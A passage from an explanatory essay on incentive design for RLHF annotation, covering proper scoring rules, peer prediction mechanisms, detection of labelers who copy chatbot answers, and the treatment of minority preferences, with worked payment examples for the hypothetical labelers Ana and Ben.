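A developer can also use check questions to reward a labeler for saying how sure she is. The developer can pay her by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which she expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she really believes. One example is the squared-error formula that Hao and Duan used to update workers' weights.

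Such a rule can pay for effort as well as honesty. Suppose the developer pays 10 cents times (1 minus the squared error). If Ana doesn't read the question, her best report is 50 per cent, which earns 7.5 cents. If she reads it and becomes 90 per cent sure of the answer, she can expect to earn 9.1 cents. Reading therefore earns her an extra 1.6 cents, which doesn't cover the 4 cents of effort. The developer would have to raise the stake from 10 cents to at least 25.

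The developer still needs to know the truth on the questions it scores. Peer prediction gets round this by scoring Ana's report against Ben's.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Ana can use her own preference to help predict Ben's. He prefers the detailed answer 40 per cent of the time when she does, and 20 per cent of the time when she prefers the brief one. A developer who knows these figures can turn her report into a prediction of Ben's report and pay her by the squared-error rule.

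If she prefers the detailed answer and says so, the developer predicts a 40 per cent chance that Ben will choose it too. She agrees with that prediction, so she expects to earn 7.6 cents. If she claims to prefer the brief answer, the developer predicts only a 20 per cent chance that Ben will choose the detailed one. She knows this is too low, and she expects to earn 7.2 cents. As long as Ben is honest, she expects to earn more by being honest too.

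Miller and colleagues introduced peer prediction in 2005, with a method that required the developer to know how labelers' opinions were related (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*). A more serious weakness is that Ana and Ben would each earn 9.6 cents by always choosing the brief answer without reading, compared with an average of 8.2 cents for honest work. Neither gains by being the only one to stop, so this is an equilibrium in which the labels contain no information. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two people answer a single question with two possible answers, and the payment depends only on those answers, such an equilibrium always exists and pays more than honesty.

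The developer can solve this by asking several questions and subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. In a design by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Shnayder and colleagues analyse, Ana earns 10 cents if she and Ben give the same answer to a shared question. She loses 10 cents if her answer to a second question matches his answer to a third. She doesn't know which questions will determine the bonus and which the penalty.

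Ben chooses the detailed answer on 25 per cent of all questions. When Ana prefers it and says so, her answer has a 40 per cent chance of matching his on the same question and a 25 per cent chance on different questions. The difference earns her 1.5 cents. If she chooses the brief answer instead, the chances are 60 and 75 per cent, and she loses 1.5 cents.

| Payment rule | Ana prefers detail and says so | Ana prefers detail but says brief | Average if both are honest | If both always say brief |
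|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4.0 cents | 6.0 cents | 7.0 cents | 10 cents |
| Scored prediction | 7.6 cents | 7.2 cents | 8.2 cents | 9.6 cents |
| Bonus minus penalty | 1.5 cents | −1.5 cents | 0.75 cents | 0 |

When a question has two possible answers, labelers earn more under this design by answering honestly than by using any other strategy, even one they all agree on. The one exception is that they would earn the same if they all reversed their answers. Equilibria with uninformative answers still exist, but they no longer pay the most.

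However, honest work earns only 0.75 cents more per question than answering without reading, so covering 4 cents of effort would require a stake of about 53 cents. Ana could then lose 53 cents on a single comparison, and the developer would need to add base pay to keep her. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) treats finding the cheapest payment between two labelers as an optimisation problem in which honest work must at least cover its cost. It also considers how to keep labelers honest when the developer has only a rough idea of what they believe about each other.

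The payment needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose labelers describe the emotion in a picture as joyful, happy, sad or angry. Someone who sees joy may expect others to say "happy", and would then earn less by answering honestly if only exact matches counted. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism therefore counts any two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance predicts. No strategy then pays more than honesty, and answering without looking always pays less. The developer has to know which answers tend to occur together, but it can estimate this from the reports if there are many questions.

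These guarantees also assume that a labeler follows the same strategy on every question. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) points out that this rules out learning, but real labelers may experiment and adjust their strategies based on what they earn.

### When every comparison is different

Standard peer prediction assumes that the questions are interchangeable, so Ben's answer to one gives a fair estimate of chance agreement on another. Comparisons between particular answers don't fit this assumption. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment that uses the connections between the comparisons.

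Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Chloe compares C and A. If Ana prefers A to B, this is some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect Ben to be more likely than Chloe to choose C. If she chooses A, she earns 10 cents if Ben chooses C and loses 10 cents if Chloe chooses C. If she chooses B, she earns 10 cents if Ben chooses B and loses 10 cents if Chloe chooses A.

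If Ana prefers A, she might put the chance of Ben choosing C at 65 per cent and the chance of Chloe choosing it at 35 per cent. Choosing A would then earn her 6.5 − 3.5 = 3 cents on average, and choosing B would lose her 3 cents. Chen and colleagues prove that, among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, none pays more than honesty. The developer may have to add comparisons to complete the sets of three, but never needs more than six times the original number. The payment also favoured honesty on real data about people's tastes in sushi and music, although the data did not fit the assumptions perfectly.

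Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model RLHF as a principal–agent problem in which labelers choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. The model makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward models do. They set out three properties that a payment rule should have. Judging by their names, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility concerns equilibria in which labelers answer without looking, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility concerns honesty when others are honest, and Effort Competitiveness concerns the reward for effort. They "hope to prove" that their proposed rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three properties, but this remains a conjecture.

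### Shortcuts and AI answers

Peer prediction assumes that labelers can agree beyond chance only by doing the work. Suppose Ana and Ben both paste every question into the same chatbot, which chooses the brief answer 75 per cent of the time. They agree on every shared question, but by chance they would agree on only 62.5 per cent. Each earns 3.75 cents per question without reading anything, five times what they would earn for honest work.

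Any shared shortcut can have this effect. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares peer prediction with a scheme that pays people based only on occasional checks against the truth. It proves that a developer who adds peer prediction needs more checks to make honesty the best choice whatever shortcut the others use. With checks alone, the developer only has to make reading worth Ana's effort. If it also pays her for matching others who take a shortcut, the checks must outweigh that reward too.

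Zhang and colleagues cite a study which found that up to 40 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. They propose that the developer ask a chatbot the same questions, and compare labelers' answers only across questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer. If Ana and Ben both copy the chatbot, and it chose the brief answer on both questions, they will both have answered "brief" each time, so the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

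Honest labelers still earn something if they share tastes that the chatbot's answers don't predict. If they agree on 72 per cent of the questions where the chatbot chose the brief answer, and would agree on 68 per cent by chance, each earns 0.4 cents per question at the same 10-cent stake.

Zhang and colleagues tested two datasets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model. When the developer and the cheaters used the same model, correcting for the developer's AI labels left people's answers with more in common than the cheaters' AI answers. This difference is enough to catch people who copy the chatbot or answer at random on some questions. In tests with simulated cheaters, the method was more robust than the alternatives. But answers from the same model usually still had something in common after the correction, so a labeler who blends her own opinion with the chatbot's might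 escape detection. To catch her, the developer may need many questions with known answers.

### Judging people who work for nothing

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two replies to the same request and asks which is better. Users are good judges of replies to their own questions, but nobody pays them to read carefully. The company also can't easily insert check questions or repeat earlier ones, because users choose what to ask.

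Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two replies with models of unequal quality. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply 74 per cent of the time. Someone who clicks at random will choose it 50 per cent of the time, and someone who pays attention half the time will choose it 62 per cent. Over 50 comparisons, an attentive user should choose it about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentive each user is, and the company discards the labels of the least attentive.

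The company first has to know how often an attentive user would choose the stronger model. A user who chooses it 60 per cent of the time may be fully attentive and find it only slightly better, or she may be attentive a fifth of the time and find it better whenever she is. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could determine the attentive user's rate by labelling a few dozen examples.

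They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They then trained a chatbot on either all the labels or only those from the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive. In one test, filtering raised the trained chatbot's win rate against its original version from 63 to 67 per cent. In three others, the win rate rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

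The gap between the two models must be large enough to reveal who is paying attention. When both replies came from the same model, the trained chatbot won 59 per cent of comparisons with or without filtering. Perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have raised this to 67 per cent. Cai and Li warn that a very large gap can also harm training, because the chatbot learns little from comparisons with very poor replies.

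The method assumes that attentive users would all choose the stronger model equally often. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter replies may therefore seem to be clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account, which would help if people's tastes vary with what they ask about. They also propose rewarding attentive users with points or badges, but that would give users a reason to choose whichever reply looks more sophisticated.

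### When honest people disagree

Peer prediction can protect an unusual opinion on a particular question, as it did when Ana preferred the detailed answer, but not a person whose tastes regularly differ from everyone else's. Suppose 80 per cent of labelers want a chatbot to lean one way on political questions and 20 per cent want the opposite. Labelers report "first" or "second", and each side's preferred answer appears first in half of the comparisons.

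An honest member of the minority agrees with a randomly chosen labeler on 20 per cent of shared questions, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a stake of 10 cents, she loses 3 cents per question by answering honestly and gains 3 cents by pretending to belong to the majority. Even clicking at random would earn her more than answering honestly. Shnayder and colleagues' basic model avoids this problem by treating labelers as interchangeable, and their mechanism can tolerate only some differences between them. Chen and colleagues likewise treat each person's choice as a noisy reading of one underlying ranking.

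Whether such a penalty is a mistake depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for labelers: extending the designers' judgment, providing independent evidence about some fact, or having authority of their own over what the system does. If Ana's job is to apply the company's safety guidelines, departing from them is an error, and check questions can detect it. If she is helping to establish a fact, other people's answers are relevant to how reliable she is. But if the developer wants to know what she prefers because her preferences count, paying her to agree with others defeats the purpose.

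All these payments also rely on the labeler caring only about the money. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. A labeler who wants to steer the model will likewise lie if the influence is worth more to her than the pay she gives up. Ana gave up only 3 cents when she hid her taste for detail.

A developer can preserve disagreement when it trains the model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of them. For each pair of answers, the share of reward models that score one answer higher should be close to the share of labelers who chose it. The developer doesn't need to know who gave which label. But the method can only reproduce the disagreement that labelers report. If the payment rule has led the minority to answer like the majority, every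 reward model will reflect the majority's view.
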